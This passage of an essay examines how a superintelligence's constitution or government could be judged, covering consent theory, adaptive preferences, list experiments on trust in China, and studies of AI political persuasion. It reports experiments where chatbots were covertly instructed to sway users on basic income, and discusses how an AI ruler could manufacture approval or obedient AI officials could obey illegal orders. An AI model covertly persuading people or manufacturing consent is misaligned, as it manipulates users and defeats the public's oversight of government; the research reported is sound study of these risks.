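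These findings are about how long constitutions last, not how good they are. A constitution may last for decades because a dictator ignores it, and Elkins and colleagues would still count it as in force. It is also hard to tell which features cause a constitution to last. Ginsburg and Melton suggest that a constitution's detail is partly a sign that its negotiators trusted each other enough to agree on it. An AI could write a very detailed constitution in a minute without creating that trust. If the AI wrote it alone, the public would also have had no part in making it.

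### Judging a draft for a particular country

We can still judge a draft before it takes effect, as long as we specify which country it is for and what people there expect of each other. Suppose the two party leaders will settle into obeying the court with probability q. Each leader gets 3 if they do and 1 if they don't, for an average payoff of 1 + 2q. A rival draft has no court and divides the ministries equally between the parties, so each leader is sure to get 2.

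If q is 80%, the court is worth 2.6 and is the better design. If q is 30%, it is worth only 1.6, and the country should divide the ministries. We can therefore judge whether the court is a good bet for a particular country, but not whether it is a good design in general. Similarly, engineers need to know the river and the traffic before they can tell from the drawings whether a bridge will hold.

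The critic is right that a government's value comes from what it does, but wrong that a draft has no value until it is put into practice. The draft's value depends on what it would probably lead people to do. This argument depends on taking the payoffs as given, and it doesn't settle who is entitled to say that 3 is better than 2.

These people include the officials who will carry out the rules. *Liberty by Design*, a 2025 essay on keeping democracy in an age of AI, argues that laws depend on "implicit guardrails", such as soldiers who refuse to fire on civilians and employees who report crimes. It says American laws would probably fail in an illiberal society, where judges would take bribes and citizens would not hold each other to account. It also argues that these guardrails could disappear if obedient AI systems replaced human officials, even if the laws stayed the same.

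Suppose that in the court game, AI systems run the police and carry out any order from whichever leader controls them. If a leader who defies the court alone now gets 4 instead of 2, each leader does better by defying the court, whatever the other does. Mutual obedience is then no longer an equilibrium, and both leaders end up with 1. A court that had worked for a century could fail without any change to the constitution. AI officials that refused illegal orders might prevent this, so a forecast for an automated government would have to account for how developers had trained its AI systems.

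### What a better predictor could add

A superintelligence could forecast the effects of a draft constitution much better than people do now. Elkins and colleagues note that scholars who advise constitutional conventions do not always have systematic evidence about the effects of different choices. An AI could compare every constitution on record, interview thousands of officials and estimate how likely they would be to obey a new court.

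Forecasting would be hardest where expectations were close to the threshold. If each leader thinks there is a 51% chance that the other will obey, the court works, but a rumour that lowered this to 49% would make it fail. A good designer would make the forecast matter less. Freezing the funds of defiant parties, for example, lowers the threshold to a third, so the court would survive a larger drop in the leaders' confidence.

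The AI's forecast could also change the result. Unlike the forecast about the car park, which defeated itself, a forecast about the court could make itself come true. If both leaders trust the AI and it announces that each is 90% likely to obey the court, obeying becomes the best choice for both. If it announces that each is 90% likely to defy the court, that forecast comes true as well. Either way, the AI would look like an excellent forecaster, even though its announcement had determined which government the country would get.

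Pilots can test some forecasts more reliably than simulated societies can. If an AI predicts that a new way of choosing judges will shorten trials, a few cities can try it and measure the result. But if a mayor ignores the local court, the national police can step in, whereas no higher authority can enforce a national constitution in the same way. A successful pilot would therefore be weak evidence that a president would obey the new judges. The pilot might also end too soon, since the risk that a constitution will end is highest at about age fifteen, according to *Are constitutions like marriage*, a blog post drawing on research into constitutional lifespans.

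Over several decades, even a very good predictor would have to allow for wars and inventions it could not foresee. In Germany's constitution of 1871, 11 of the 78 articles dealt with railways and the telegraph. An AI drafting for the long term could leave such matters to ordinary law and make the constitution easy to amend, as Norway's has been. But a president like Vargas could then use the amendment procedure to stay in office, so the AI would also have to predict who was likely to hold power and what other people would let them do.

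## Whether only the governed can judge their government

In the court game, peace was worth 3 to each leader and fighting was worth 1 by assumption. In a real country, somebody has to judge how good life is under the court. The subjects-only view leaves this judgment to the governed, and people who hold it may mean any of three things: that the governed have the best evidence about how their government is doing, that nobody else has the right to decide whether to keep it, or that a government is good simply because the governed endorse it. On the third reading, there is no further fact for an outsider to get right or wrong.

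A tenant may know better than anyone whether the bedroom is cold, and only the tenant can decide whether to renew the lease. But a tenant who calls the flat good could be wrong, for example if the water pipes are made of lead.

### The user of the house

The claim about evidence goes back at least to Aristotle's *Politics*. Aristotle was answering the argument that only doctors can judge a doctor's work, and people who know geometry are best at choosing a geometrician, so ordinary citizens should neither elect officials nor hold them to account. He replied that the maker of a thing is not always its best judge. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter, and a guest judges a feast better than the cook.

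Aristotle also thought that many ordinary people might judge better together than a few good ones, because each contributes some good sense, just as a feast that many people bring food to can be better than one that a single host provides. He doubted that this was true of every crowd. He concluded that ordinary citizens should elect officials and call them to account, as the Athenian lawgiver Solon allowed, but should not hold the highest offices individually.

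His examples also show the limits of a user's judgment. The pilot uses rudders but is also a trained expert. The guest can tell that the oysters taste good but not that they will make everyone ill tomorrow. Likewise, citizens know whether a clinic turned them away, but they may not know that the pension fund is running out of money, or how they would have fared under a constitution their country has never tried.

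The American philosopher John Dewey similarly wrote in 1927 that the wearer of a shoe knows best that it pinches and where, even if the shoemaker is the best judge of how to fix it. He was responding to people who wanted experts to rule because they thought the public too ignorant. Experts who become a separate class, he argued, lose touch with the needs they are supposed to serve and develop interests of their own. He thought elections help because people have to discuss their troubles before they vote, and some needs come to light only in that discussion.

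In Dewey's comparison, the wearer knows where the shoe pinches and the shoemaker decides how to fix it. By that reasoning, a superintelligence could design institutions as long as people could tell it what problems those institutions caused them. But Dewey gave experts a smaller job than the shoemaker's. He wanted them to discover and publish facts, and he thought the public needed only enough skill to judge how those facts bore on its common concerns. An AI that talked with every citizen would be less out of touch than the experts he had in mind. But if people discover some of their needs by arguing with each other, an AI that talked with each person privately could miss those needs.

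The governed have the best evidence on some matters, which is a good reason to consult them about any design and to keep consulting them afterwards. It doesn't make them the only judges, because outsiders may have better evidence on other matters.

### The right to decide

The best-known argument that the decision belongs to the governed is consent theory, which John Locke made famous in the seventeenth century. According to this theory, people are born equal and owe no government obedience unless they have promised it. Nobody would give up their liberty without getting something in return, so the promise is conditional. If a ruler fails to provide justice and protection, the ruler has broken the agreement and the subjects may resist. Locke concluded that absolute monarchy is not a form of civil government, and that no government may tax people without their consent or their representatives'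 consent.

Hume agrees in *Of the Original Contract* that the people's consent is "the best and most sacred" foundation of government, but argues that hardly any government has ever had it. Nearly all began in conquest or usurpation. Even in England's revolution of 1688, a majority of some seven hundred people changed the monarch on behalf of almost ten million. In democratic Athens, counting women, slaves and foreigners, less than a tenth of the people who had to obey the laws ever voted on them.

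An ancient agreement would not bind people living now, because parents cannot make promises for their distant descendants. Hume observes that if one generation left all at once and the next replaced it, as with silkworms, each generation could choose its own government. But people die and are born every hour, so newcomers always find a government already in place.

Defenders of consent theory say that people consent tacitly by staying in a country they could leave. Hume answers that a poor peasant who speaks no foreign language and lives from day to day on his wages has no real choice. He compares this to saying that a man consents to a captain's authority by staying on a ship, even though he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

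Tacit consent would also wrongly give a usurper the right to rule. Suppose a usurper banishes the king and keeps such tight control for twelve years that nobody even complains. The king then returns with a foreign army, and the people rejoice. They have lived quietly under both men, so if living quietly is consent, they consented to both. Hume thinks they accept the king because they believe he is already their rightful ruler, not because they believe their acceptance makes him so.

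Hume's last objection is that we don't need the promise to explain why people should obey their government. He argues that people should keep their promises because society could not survive if they didn't. But society could not survive without obedience to government either, so the same reason supports obedience directly.

This explains why people should obey some government, but it helps much less in deciding who should choose between two governments that would both keep order. A supporter of the right of the governed to decide can therefore drop Locke's claim that governments began by consent, and ask for real consent from now on. Hume says that the truest tacit consent comes from a foreigner who settles in a country knowing its laws. A new town with AI-designed rules, where every resident had chosen to come and could afford to leave, would have more consent behind it than almost any state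 in Hume's essay, at least until children were born there who had not chosen to live under its rules.

Even if the governed have the right to decide, they can decide badly. A patient may refuse an operation that would save her life. The surgeon must respect her refusal, but it doesn't make him wrong about the operation. Similarly, citizens could have the right to reject a superintelligence's constitution and still be worse off for doing so. Their right to decide limits what anyone may impose on them, but it doesn't determine whether a superintelligence could design a better government or know that it had done so.

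### If endorsement is what makes a government good

The economist James Buchanan came close to saying that agreement is what makes a government good. In *The Limits of Liberty* (1975), he writes that rules for living together will not come "from on high". People have to use their own intelligence, mainly to find and maintain agreement with each other, which he considers harder than solving scientific problems. He places ultimate value on process, and by implication defines as good whatever emerges from agreement among free people, whatever anyone thinks of the outcome. In a blunter passage, quoted by the economics blogger DBx (2020) in *Quotation of the Day*, he says that an external observer cannot set criteria for goodness independently of that process.

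On this view, a superintelligence's draft would not count as good until free people agreed to it. But the AI could look for proposals that everyone would accept, such as the gym charges of 62, 19 and 9.

A harder problem is whose agreement counts. Buchanan means everyone's, and he accepts the awkward consequence that if no change to the existing order could win everyone's agreement, we must judge that order Pareto optimal, even if some people are unhappy with it. An order is Pareto optimal when nobody can gain unless somebody else loses.

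The three constitutions from the earlier example show how strongly this test favors whatever is already in force. A country that starts with A will keep it, because city dwellers and farmers would lose from either change. A country that starts with B will keep it, because the islanders would lose from either change. If it starts with C, the islanders will block A, and the other two groups will block B. All three constitutions therefore pass the test once they are in place, including A, which leaves the islanders with a score of 1. The groups that gain from a change could sometimes break the deadlock by compensating the losers, but they would be bargaining from a starting point that, if Hume is right, was probably set by conquest.

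A less demanding test would measure how many people find a constitution acceptable. Suppose each group endorses any constitution that gives it at least a minimum score.

| Constitution (scores for city dwellers, farmers, islanders) | Who endorses it if the minimum is 5 | Who endorses it if the minimum is 7 |
|---|---|---|
| A (10, 10, 1) | City dwellers and farmers | City dwellers and farmers |
| B (6, 6, 5) | Everyone | Nobody |
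| C (9, 7, 3) | City dwellers and farmers | City dwellers and farmers |

Life under B is the same in both columns, but if endorsement makes a government good, B is the best of the three when people expect little and the worst when they expect more. It is odd that B could become a better constitution just because people lowered their expectations, though some people will find that acceptable, since a government that disappoints everybody has failed in one obvious sense.

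If majority endorsement makes a government good, it also follows that when 60% of citizens approve of their government, the 40% who call it bad are mistaken by definition, and they become right once they persuade enough of the others. They would surely say they had been right all along. People who are still deciding whether to approve also need reasons, so they ask whether the courts are fair and whether they can afford the rent. Learning that the government will be good if they approve of it would not help them decide.

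### A justification for each person

The philosopher Bernard Williams links acceptance to legitimacy, which he distinguishes from a state's other virtues. In *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), he argues that the first question in politics is how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions for cooperation. A state that answers it by terrorising people has become part of the problem. Williams therefore thinks a legitimate state must offer each of its subjects a justification of its power, and that the power itself cannot be the justification. He calls this the basic legitimation demand.

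The demand arises when a state coerces people and claims that they would be wrong to fight back. The Spartans made no such claim about the helots, whom they had subjugated and openly regarded as enemies. In at least one period, Spartan officials renewed a declaration of war on the helots on taking office. Williams regards the relationship as warfare inside a state's borders, and the helots' revolts as attempts to fight back.

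A state can offer everyone a justification without persuading them all. The political theorist Edward Hall, in *Bernard Williams and the Basic Legitimation Demand*, defends Williams against critics who thought he required unanimity. Williams wanted the justification to satisfy "a substantial number of the people" and expected anarchists and bandits, among others, to reject it. He gave no figure because he thought who has to be satisfied depends on political circumstances. Hall adds that people need only find their state an acceptable way to live with others whose interests and morals differ from theirs, even if they don't think it ideal. An islander could prefer constitution B and still accept C on those terms.

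Edward Hall also answers an objection by the philosopher Charles Larmore, who argues that any justification of state power must rest on some idea of justice that does not come from the state. Hall replies that people judge what makes sense to them using values that come from their history, and that Williams never denied that these judgments involve values. This may be enough to defend Williams, but Larmore's point is still a problem for the subjects-only view. If a subject rejects the state's justification because the courts favour the rich, an outsider can check whether the courts do.

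Williams therefore supports only part of the subjects-only view. He held that a state needs its subjects' acceptance to be legitimate, but that a legitimate state can still govern badly. He also thought that some past states had been legitimate without being liberal, although in the modern world generally only liberal states could be legitimate.

### Slavery and sour grapes

Critics of the view that only the governed can judge their government often point out that whole societies once accepted slavery. In the first book of the *Politics*, for example, Aristotle says that a master and a "natural" slave can be useful to each other and even friends, though he excludes people enslaved by law or conquest. But slaves are among the governed too, so if only the masters approved, a defender can reply that nobody counted the slaves, who might have condemned the system.

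The harder case is a slave who sincerely accepts slavery. Most people today would say that slavery is still bad for him, and that a government that enforces it is to that extent bad. If they are right, his acceptance doesn't make either good.

Slavery is also a difficult example for Hume's essay. He writes that general opinion is the only standard for settling moral questions, and that "New discoveries are not to be expected in these matters." By that standard, the first people to condemn all slavery were mistaken, because most nations practiced it. Opinion has since reversed almost completely, and it is hard to describe the change without saying that people learned something.

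The contented slave may have what Elster calls an adaptive preference, which is a preference someone forms by adjusting to limited options. Elster's *Sour grapes*, a chapter first published in 1983, starts from the fable of a hungry fox who cannot reach some ripe grapes and decides that they are sour. If satisfying wants is all that matters, the fox loses nothing when the grapes are kept from him. But he thinks they are sour only because he can't have them, so it is difficult to use his wants to justify keeping them from him.

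The fox in the fable wrongly believes the grapes are sour, and one taste would correct him. Another fox might stop wanting grapes without believing anything false about them, and telling him they were ripe would make no difference.

The economist Amartya Sen and the philosopher Martha Nussbaum worried more about people who learn to deny themselves things. *Sen and the Art of Motorcycle Maintenance*, which discusses young people who had rejected higher education, contrasts this self-denial with the fox's rationalising. All three thinkers conclude that deprivation is likely to distort what people report about their own well-being. A girl whose family never expected her to study may sincerely say that university isn't for her.

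Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are a bad basis for social policy. She proposes a list of central capabilities, things that everyone should be able to do or be, including many that people have long preferred not to grant women. Her list therefore overrides some preferences of people who would withhold these capabilities from others, and some preferences of people who have learned to live without them.

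Sen's *Gender and Cooperative Conflicts* begins with the related problem that many writers on development treat a poor family as a single unit. A government that asks only the head of each household how things are going may never hear about his wife's hardships, and even if it asks her, she may no longer see them as hardships.

Breakey writes in *Adaptive Preferences and the Hellenistic Insight* that few commentators would dismiss adaptive preferences altogether. A violinist who loses her hearing and comes to love painting has adjusted to a limit, and it would be insulting to tell her that her love of painting doesn't count. But she did not lose her hearing because of a policy. When a government has denied people something it could provide, their contentment without it is poor evidence that they are governed well.

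People's approval of a superintelligence's government after twenty years would therefore be weaker evidence for it than it first seems. They might approve because their lives had improved, or because they had stopped imagining any other way to live.

### Which endorsements count

One reply is to count only informed and reflective endorsement, the approval people would give if they knew the facts, understood the alternatives and had thought carefully. This excludes the judgment of the fox who is wrong about the grapes, and that of a slave who accepts slavery only because he believes his master is naturally superior.

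People who have learned to want little are a harder case. The girl who thinks that university isn't for her might change her mind only after spending a year there, so careful thought may require new experience. But a year in a monastery and a year in a bank could lead the same person to different values. Whoever decides which experiences count as making someone well informed will partly decide what that person endorses.

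If a government is judged by whether the governed would endorse it after informed reflection, their values remain the standard, but others can apply it too. A superintelligence that predicted the results of that reflection could claim that people would approve of its government if they understood it, even as they voted against it. The claim might be true. A later vote could test it, but only if the people could still remove the government by then.

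Williams offers a different reply, which he calls the critical theory principle. Acceptance of a justification doesn't count if the coercive power being justified produced the acceptance. The usurper in Hume's example fails this test because his garrisons produced the twelve years of silence. So does a master who has beaten his slave into agreeing that slavery is justified.

Williams admits it is difficult to decide what coercive power has "produced". Nearly every state runs schools, and most of them teach children to respect its constitution. If acceptance shaped by any such influence doesn't count, no government can pass Williams's test, but if only direct threats disqualify it, a government that has drilled its people since childhood can pass easily. Newey's *Real legitimation, anarchism and power loop* interprets Williams as asking whether the ruled would still accept their rulers if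 they were not subject to force. That helps with the usurper, but it is hard to say what people would think about a state if it had never taught or punished them.

Aytac (2021), in *Political Realism and Epistemic Constraints*, argues that the principle is really a test of what people could accept on reflection, and that this conflicts with Williams's aim of drawing political standards from political life itself. If Aytac is right, anyone who applies the principle must also say what counts as good reflection.

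Even so, Williams's principle keeps more of the subjects-only view than informed endorsement does. The governed still give the verdict, and an outsider judges only whether it is valid, just as an election official can throw out a stuffed ballot box without deciding who should have won. But if none of their verdicts are valid, the subjects-only view provides no way to tell whether the government is good. The principle also covers only coercive power, so an AI adviser that commanded no police and won people over by persuasion alone would not breach it.

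### People who are affected but not governed

Suppose a government dams a river, which pleases all its citizens but deprives farmers across the border of water. If only the governed can judge a government, the farmers have no standing to call this one bad, although it hurt them most. Athens ruled over islands whose inhabitants had no vote in its assembly, and a poll of Athenian citizens would have missed them too. Williams's demand doesn't help the farmers, because it covers only people whom the state claims a right to rule. He says that crimes against stateless people are still crimes, but the demand alone doesn't explain why.

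A defender could say that the government is good for its citizens and that the citizens were judging only that. This is consistent, but it leaves open whether the government is good once we count everyone, which the citizens can't settle by themselves.

The more ambitious reply is to let everyone affected by a government judge it, whether or not they must obey it. This keeps Dewey's idea that the people who feel a government's effects should assess it.

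Giving a vote to everyone a government affects raises practical questions that don't arise when only the governed judge it. If a country of five million people affects fifty million neighbours, equal votes would let the neighbours control it. Weighting votes by how much each person is affected would require somebody to measure the effects. Who gets a vote would also depend on what the government is considering, since a dam on the northern river affects different farmers from a dam on the southern one. A superintelligence that forecast the effects would therefore help decide who got a vote.

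Some of those affected by a government cannot judge it. Young children must obey their government but don't understand it well enough to judge it. If we wait until they grow up, the government will have educated them, and their approval may again reflect adaptive preferences. People born two centuries from now will inherit today's debts and nuclear waste, and a generation that unanimously approved of its government could still leave them very little. Laws also determine how farmers keep billions of animals, which can never judge those laws.

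Children, future people and animals need somebody else to judge a government on their behalf, using evidence about what is good for them. A horse cannot tell anyone that its shoe pinches, but a vet can often work it out from the way the horse walks, and another vet can check. Anyone who thinks these groups count must therefore accept that outsiders can sometimes judge a government correctly. A superintelligence might understand these groups' interests better than any human trustee, but they could not dismiss it if it served them badly.

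## How approval is measured and how a ruler can shape it

Most adults can say what they think of their government, but finding out is still difficult. Researchers look at how people vote, what they tell pollsters, and whether they move abroad, protest or obey. All of these depend on more than approval, and a government can influence every one of them.

### Votes, migration, protest and obedience

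A secret ballot lets people judge their rulers without fear, and in a fair election their votes decide who governs. But voters can only choose among the candidates on offer. Someone who votes for the governing party may dislike it but fear the opposition more. Elections also rarely measure approval of the system itself. A voter who helps vote out a government may still strongly support the constitution that makes this possible.

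Pollsters can ask about the constitution, the courts and rubbish collection separately, and can reach people who don't vote. But people usually have nothing at stake when they answer, so they may not think hard about it, and under a repressive government an honest answer may be dangerous.

Moving abroad is a major upheaval, so it is harder to dismiss as insincere than a stated opinion. More than two million East Germans left for the West before their government built the Berlin Wall in 1961, while official results gave the government's candidates over 99% of the vote. Far fewer people left afterward because the wall stopped them, not because they had come to like the government. Like the poor peasant in Hume's essay, people who stay may have no real choice. New arrivals don't necessarily endorse a government either. Millions of foreigners work in the Gulf monarchies because wages are higher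 there than at home, and few would say they came for the political system.

The size of a protest can be a poor guide to how many people are unhappy, as the sociologist Mark Granovetter showed in 1978. Suppose ten neighbours all dislike their mayor. One will protest alone, another will join once one person is protesting, another once two are, and so on, up to a neighbour who will join once nine are. All ten end up protesting. But if the neighbour who would have joined one protester now waits for two, the first protester stays alone, although everyone dislikes the mayor as much as before. The economist Timur Kuran used similar reasoning to explain why the eastern European revolutions of 1989 surprised almost everyone.

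Obedience is usually even weaker evidence of approval. Employees pay income tax because their employers deduct it before they see the money, and drivers keep to the correct side of the road under any government. Obedience is informative mainly where people could get away with disobeying, for example when a plumber declares cash that no inspector could trace. A superintelligence that could trace all cash would collect more tax, but the plumber's declaration would no longer be evidence of approval.

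### List experiments

Suppose 90% of people tell a pollster that they support their country's leader, but some of them may be lying out of fear. A list experiment lets them answer without revealing their own view. The pollster randomly divides 1,000 people into two groups of 500. One group reads three harmless statements, such as "I enjoy watching football", and each person says how many they agree with, but not which ones. The average is 1.8. The other group does the same with a list that also includes "I support the leader", and its average is 2.4.

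Because people were assigned to the groups at random, both groups should agree with the harmless statements about equally often. The extra 0.6 must therefore come from the added statement, so about 60% of people support the leader. The direct question overstated support by 30 percentage points.

This secrecy makes the estimate less precise. If people's counts have a standard deviation of 0.8, the margin of error is about 10 points, so real support could easily be 50% or 70%. Asking the same 1,000 people directly would give a margin of about 2 points. The secrecy also fails for anyone who agrees with nothing on the list, because an answer of zero reveals that they don't support the leader. Researchers therefore try to choose harmless items so that few people will agree with all of them or none of them.

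Careless answers can be mistaken for fear. People who pick a number at random will average 1.5 on a list of three and 2 on a list of four, so their answers imply 50% support whatever they think of the leader. If 90% of people support the leader but a fifth of respondents answer at random, the estimate falls to 82% even though nobody lied.

### Trust in the Chinese government

People in China report very high approval of their government when researchers ask them directly. The China Project's *Do Chinese people support their government?* describes a Harvard study of more than 31,000 citizens between 2003 and 2016, which found them generally happier with their government than ever. The article warns that such figures may not reflect how well the government performs.

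*Making the List* (Nicholson and Huang, 2022) compared direct questions with list experiments in an online survey of 1,602 people in China in 2018, just after the government had removed the presidential term limit. One group said how many of four kinds of people they trusted: neighbours, schoolmates or colleagues, drug users and the police. Other groups saw the same list with either the central or the local government added. A separate list tested support for removing the term limit.

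| Question | Asked directly | List experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Trust the central government | 90.4% | 76.7% |
| Trust the local government | 72.3% | 67.0% |
| Support removing the term limit | 59.6% | 37.0% |

The term-limit figures exclude people who gave a neutral answer to the direct question. The 37% estimate is too imprecise to prove that most people opposed the change, but it is not evidence that most supported it. Apparently, people could trust the government and still have doubts about what it did.

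Besides fear, a social norm may have led some people to exaggerate their trust. Those who habitually adjust their behaviour to make a good impression overstated their trust in the central government more than others did. High earners overstated their trust in both levels of government, but low earners did not. Nicholson and Huang had expected this, because people who have done well under a system have more to lose by criticising it.

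Researchers disagree about the size of the exaggeration. The political scientist Wenfang Tang found a gap of only 4 points in a face-to-face national survey in 2012–13. Li, Shi and Zhu later found a gap of 28 points online, and Robinson and Tannenberg found 25. Nicholson and Huang suggest that survey methods and dates may each explain part of the difference. Online samples in China are also younger and more educated than the country as a whole. Hickel reports in *Support for government in China* that even the studies with the largest gaps put trust or confidence in national leaders and government at 62% and 66%.

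*In Search of Self-Censorship* (2020) describes another test, which compares how often people say "don't know" or refuse to answer on questions about the regime and on less sensitive political questions. The test can detect people who avoid answering but not people who lie. The paper also cites experiments in which Chinese respondents did not give more politically correct answers when told that a survey came from the Communist Party. They may have been honest either way, or they may have assumed the Party could read any survey.

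The results also vary between autocracies. In Russia, Timothy Frye and colleagues ran list experiments in 2015 and estimated support for Vladimir Putin at roughly 80%, only a few points lower than when people were asked directly.

Most of these estimates suggest that a majority of Chinese citizens support their government, but that the government or its citizens exaggerate how much support it has. A list experiment can only correct for people hiding their opinions. If a government has censored the news for decades, a citizen may sincerely trust it because he has never heard about its failures, and the estimate will still include his support.

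### What approval is worth as evidence

Imagine 200 new systems of government, half of them good and half bad. After ten years, the people living under them approve of 90 of the good systems and 30 of the bad ones, because people sometimes misjudge their government. Of the 120 approved systems, 90 are good. Learning that a system's people approve of it should therefore raise the probability that it is good from 50% to 75%.

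If every ruler can produce approval at will, people approve of 90 good systems and 90 bad ones. Half of the approved systems are then bad, so learning that people approve of a system doesn't change the probability that it is good. If only half of the bad rulers have this power, people approve of 90 good systems and 60 bad ones, and approval raises that probability to 60%.

Disapproval also becomes uninformative if rulers can produce approval at will. In the original case, people disapprove of 10 good systems and 70 bad ones, so a system they disapprove of has a 12.5% chance of being good. That makes disapproval stronger evidence than approval was. When rulers can produce approval at will, people disapprove of 10 good systems and 10 bad ones, so a critic can't infer from their disapproval whether a system is good.

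More measurements would not necessarily help. Two independent signs of approval, each three times as likely under a good system as under a bad one, would raise the probability that the system is good from 50% to 90%. But a survey and a referendum are not independent if the same chatbot persuaded everyone to approve before both.

If a superintelligence could win approval whatever it did, that approval would not be proof that it governed well, whether it was well-meaning or tyrannical.

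### How persuasive AI already is

In Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues' *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), 76,977 British adults each discussed politics with one of 19 AI models, across 707 issues in all. Participants rated their agreement with a political opinion out of 100 before and after a conversation averaging nine minutes, and the researchers compared them with people who had no such conversation. An average version of the AI moved opinions by 9.4 points. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by 15.9 points, or by 26.5 among people who had initially disagreed.

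Telling a model to be as persuasive as possible produced a shift of about 8.3 points, while telling it to use facts and evidence produced about 10.6. Giving the model information about the individual never made more than 1 point of difference. Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also found that tailored messages were not clearly better than a generic one. They found no clear advantage for interactive messages either, whereas in the British experiments a conversation was 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message.

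Hackenburg and colleagues checked 466,769 of the models' claims and rated 81% accurate. In the most persuasive conversations, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The falsehoods were probably a by-product of making so many claims, because telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive.

AI can also be more persuasive than people who argue professionally or competitively. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, and offered prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters chose the issues and had three weeks' notice, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than they did. Many of the debaters then spent eight hours studying and practising against the AI that had beaten them, and it still moved opinions 4.1 points further.

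The AI's advantage disappeared when the researchers made it write short messages at human speed. Normally it wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while human debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. This let it fit far more factual claims into each conversation. Listeners were about as likely to think a speaker had made things up whether few or many of the speaker's claims were inaccurate.

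The effects fade over time. In the 2025 experiments, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. In the contest with the debaters and other human persuaders, the AI's effect fell from 12.9 points to 1.9 after a median of ten months, and the humans' fell from 7.3 points to a level that the researchers couldn't distinguish from zero. But a ruler who can choose when to speak to voters could do it the week before a referendum, and wouldn't need the effect to last ten months.

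*Persuading voters using human-artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin, Czarnek and colleagues, 2025) tested AI persuasion during national elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. Talking with a model that argued for one of the two leading candidates changed voters' preferences more than video advertisements typically do. Nature Asia (2025) cautions that participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and quotes two outside researchers who worry that models can spread "uneven inaccuracies" even when instructed to be truthful.

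AI can change what people do as well as what they think. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports two experiments with 14,779 British adults. In the second, a conversation with AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign a real petition, using their name and email address, on a subject such as nuclear disarmament or democratic reform. The methods that changed opinions most did not produce the most signatures. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the cause, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already did.

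This weakens petitions as evidence of public opinion, because an AI can make a movement look bigger without changing anyone's mind. It could also encourage supporters, but not opponents, to come forward. But persuading people to face armed police at a protest would be much harder than persuading them to sign a petition.

### Persuasion in everyday use

All these experiments paid people to discuss a topic the researchers had chosen, whereas in ordinary life people ask chatbots about things like recipes and spreadsheets. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, built their own chatbot and gave it to 3,160 voters in California, Florida and South Dakota. After four weeks of normal use, the researchers secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against their users' views on universal basic income (a regular payment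 to everyone) whenever the subject came up naturally. Other people used an unmodified chatbot for the same eight weeks, and some of them then had one openly persuasive conversation.

The open conversation moved support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 21 percentage points towards the side being argued. Eight weeks of covert persuasion moved it by only 1 point, too little to distinguish from no effect. On a broader measure of opinion, covert persuasion had a real but tiny effect of 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the open conversation.

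The chatbot had few chances to persuade. It mentioned basic income in about 3.4% of conversations, and four in ten people in the covert group never saw it mentioned, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. People whose habits gave the chatbot more openings were no more persuaded than others. Some participants noticed something was wrong, and the covert group was less willing to keep using the chatbot or recommend it.

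If 40% of citizens approved of a government, a shift the size of the covert one would raise its approval to 41%, and one the size of the open one would raise it to 61%, enough to win a referendum comfortably. Opinions of a government would probably be harder to move than opinions of basic income, which Velez and colleagues chose partly because few Americans have firm views about it. On the other hand, they gave their chatbot restrained instructions and no special training in persuasion.

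The most reassuring part of the result may not apply to a ruler. A company that lectures its users can lose them to a competitor, but citizens who need the government's AI to renew a passport or claim a pension can't easily switch. A government could also make the open conversation compulsory, for instance as a briefing before voting. Opposition parties could respond with their own AI, unless the government controlled which positions the available models could be used to argue for.

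These experiments therefore don't show that present AI can produce approval at will, especially in secret. They provide much less evidence about a superintelligence that talks with everyone every day for twenty years.

Approval won by persuasion can still be good evidence. If an AI truthfully tells people that their new hospital has halved deaths from heart attacks, their approval becomes better informed. But approval is poor evidence if the AI could have won the same approval for a hospital that had saved nobody. Unlike Williams's rule about coercion, this test also covers a ruler who relies on charm.

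It also helps explain why the votes in the Democratic AI game were good evidence. The AI that designed the rule could not talk to the players, so it could win their votes only through what the rule did for them.

A government that wanted meaningful approval ratings could use the method of Velez and colleagues. It could choose a tenth of citizens at random and stop its AI from discussing politics with them. If 80% of everyone else approved of the government but only 50% of this group did, about 30 points of approval would have come from the conversations. The true figure might be higher, because people in the group would still talk to neighbours who had discussed politics with the AI. Outside researchers would have to run the comparison, since a government that could shape public opinion could presumably also influence the report.

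### What people say about AI rule now

Polls from late 2026 suggest that most Americans don't want AI to govern them. *Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports that the firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 adults about futures that AI companies regard as successes. *Rule by AI* (Koenfucius, 2026) describes two more of the firm's questions, one about living like pets and one about a benevolent superintelligence. Other polls asked about human control in general. They include the AP-NORC poll covered in *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) and the survey in *People More Worried about AI and Care Less about AI Welfare* (Sentience Institute, 2026).

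| Poll | Subject of the question | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Blue Rose Research | Living in a world run by superintelligent AI | 59% reject it |
| Blue Rose Research | Humans making all major decisions | 68% want this |
| Blue Rose Research | A benevolent superintelligence that prevents harm | About 60% reject it |
| Blue Rose Research | A carefree life like that of well-kept "pet dogs" | About two thirds reject it |
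| AP-NORC | The government keeping AI under human control | About 80% call it extremely or very important |
| Sentience Institute | AI being subservient to humans | 85% want this |

These questions are about who is in charge. Someone could give the majority's answer to all six and still be happy for an AI to draft a pensions law that a parliament then debated and amended.

Teslo argues that Americans are rejecting AI "gone right", not only AI gone wrong. The answers about a benevolent superintelligence support this, but respondents may not have believed it would be benevolent. In Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of Americans were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. A person with that worry might reject any powerful AI, even one the pollster described as benevolent.

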